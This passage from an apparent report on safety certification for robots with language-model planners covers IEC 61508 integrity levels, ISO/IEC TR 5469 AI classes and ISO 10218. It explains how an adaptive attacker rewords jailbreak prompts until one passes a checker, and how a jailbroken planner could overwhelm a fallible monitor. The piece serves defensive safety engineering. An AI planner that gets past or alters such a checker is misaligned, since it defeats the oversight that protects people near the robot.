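The formula assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the same distribution. An attacker who adapts violates this assumption by changing the prompt after each refusal, based on what they have learned, and reusing a prompt once it works.

Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets past the checker. A test with 35 random wordings has a 3.4 per cent chance of finding one that works. An attacker who tries 1,000 random wordings has a 63 per cent chance, and a clever search will need far fewer attempts. Once the attacker finds such a wording, every attack that uses it may succeed, even though the average success rate over all wordings is still 0.1 per cent.

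For attacks, the number of attempts before the first success is more informative than a failure rate. A report should also state what the attacker could see, such as the formulas or the map, and how many model calls they could make. Testers can count all the attempts in an attack as one trial and repeat the attack on different goals. The result still applies only to attackers who use the same method with the same limit on model calls.

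Independence can also fail without an attacker. Zhan and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour varies with the prompt, the temperature setting and the version the provider is running. A record of clean runs may no longer apply after the provider updates the model. An automaton doesn't change this way, which is a reason to test it separately and keep the results.

### What the safety standards require

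IEC 61508, which Yang and colleagues call ISO 61508, is the general standard for electronic systems that keep machinery safe. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, the lowest level, SIL 1, allows at most one dangerous failure in ten demands. For functions that work often or continuously, the limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

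The level applies to the whole safety function. For a rule about knives and children, that function includes the camera, the program that detects the child, the automaton and whatever stops the arm. If the detector misses one child in five, even a faultless automaton can't compensate.

IEC also explains how existing software can qualify for a SIL through its record of use. At 95 per cent confidence, SIL 1 requires 300 demands without a failure and SIL 3 requires 30,000. The SIL 1 requirement is cautious, since 300 demands without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 1 per cent, and SIL 1 allows up to 10 per cent. Software that works continuously needs three million hours without a failure for SIL 1. That is more than 340 years for one robot running day and night, or about four months for 1,000 robots.

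There must also be more than 100 runs, they must be independent and resemble real use, and testers must be able to detect failures reliably. RoboGuard's 35 prompts would fail the conditions on number and independence. These figures are guidance from the 2000 edition, and meeting them is not enough for certification. IEC closed voting in November 2026 on a new edition that revises this guidance.

The standard also covers how engineers specify, build and review software. Temporal logic has an advantage here because IEC lists it among the formal methods for proving that a program is correct.

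Machine learning fits less easily into existing safety standards. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for class III. Deep-learning models usually belong to class II or III.

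The report also describes the setup most of this work uses, in which a non-AI supervisor keeps an AI controller within safe limits. It adds that a monitor for a moving system must act while the system can still reach a safe state, as a shield does.

A draft of the next edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes. According to the British standards body BSI's page *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the new edition would cover class I, and class II only together with a separate AI specification. It would also require engineers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards. For a robot with a language-model planner, those actions would presumably include jailbreaks.

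### The industrial-robot standard

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers industrial robots in workplaces that exclude the public. It explicitly leaves out service robots and household products, so it doesn't cover a kitchen robot, although ANSI, the American standards body, says its principles can be useful for other robots.

The new edition sets requirements for safety functions such as emergency stops, limits on speed and stopping distance, and keeping a robot away from people. It also adds cybersecurity requirements. Most of the safety functions depend on positions, speeds and forces rather than on facts such as whether a bottle contains bleach.

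*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot-control maker KEBA, lists three ways to meet the standard's minimum reliability. One is SIL 2 with a dangerous-failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one such failure in 258 years of operation. The consultancy IBF Solutions says the standard has largely replaced its single blanket level with levels for individual safety functions. The European version has been a harmonised standard under the EU's Machinery Directive since September 2026.

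### Which parts could comply

The standards don't rule on any of the checkers described here. Applying their criteria suggests the following:

| Part | Prospects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton with approved rules, or a small shield | Good | It is an ordinary program, and engineers can test every transition |
| Speed limits, distance limits and emergency stop | Good | ISO 10218 already covers these functions for industrial robots |
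| Propositions from a camera | Uncertain | They depend on a learned model inside the safety function |
| Rules written by a language model during the task | Poor | An error removes the protection, and no accepted method limits how often this happens |
| Language-model planner | May not need to comply | It can stay outside the safety function if it can't bypass or alter the checker |

A planner's behaviour still matters when the planner is outside the safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a separate category for AI that affects a safety function indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. Suppose a checker fails in one demand out of ten, the most that SIL 1 allows. If the planner proposes one dangerous action a year, the checker will let one through every ten years on average. If a jailbroken planner proposes 100 a day, and the failures are independent, about ten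 will get through every day.
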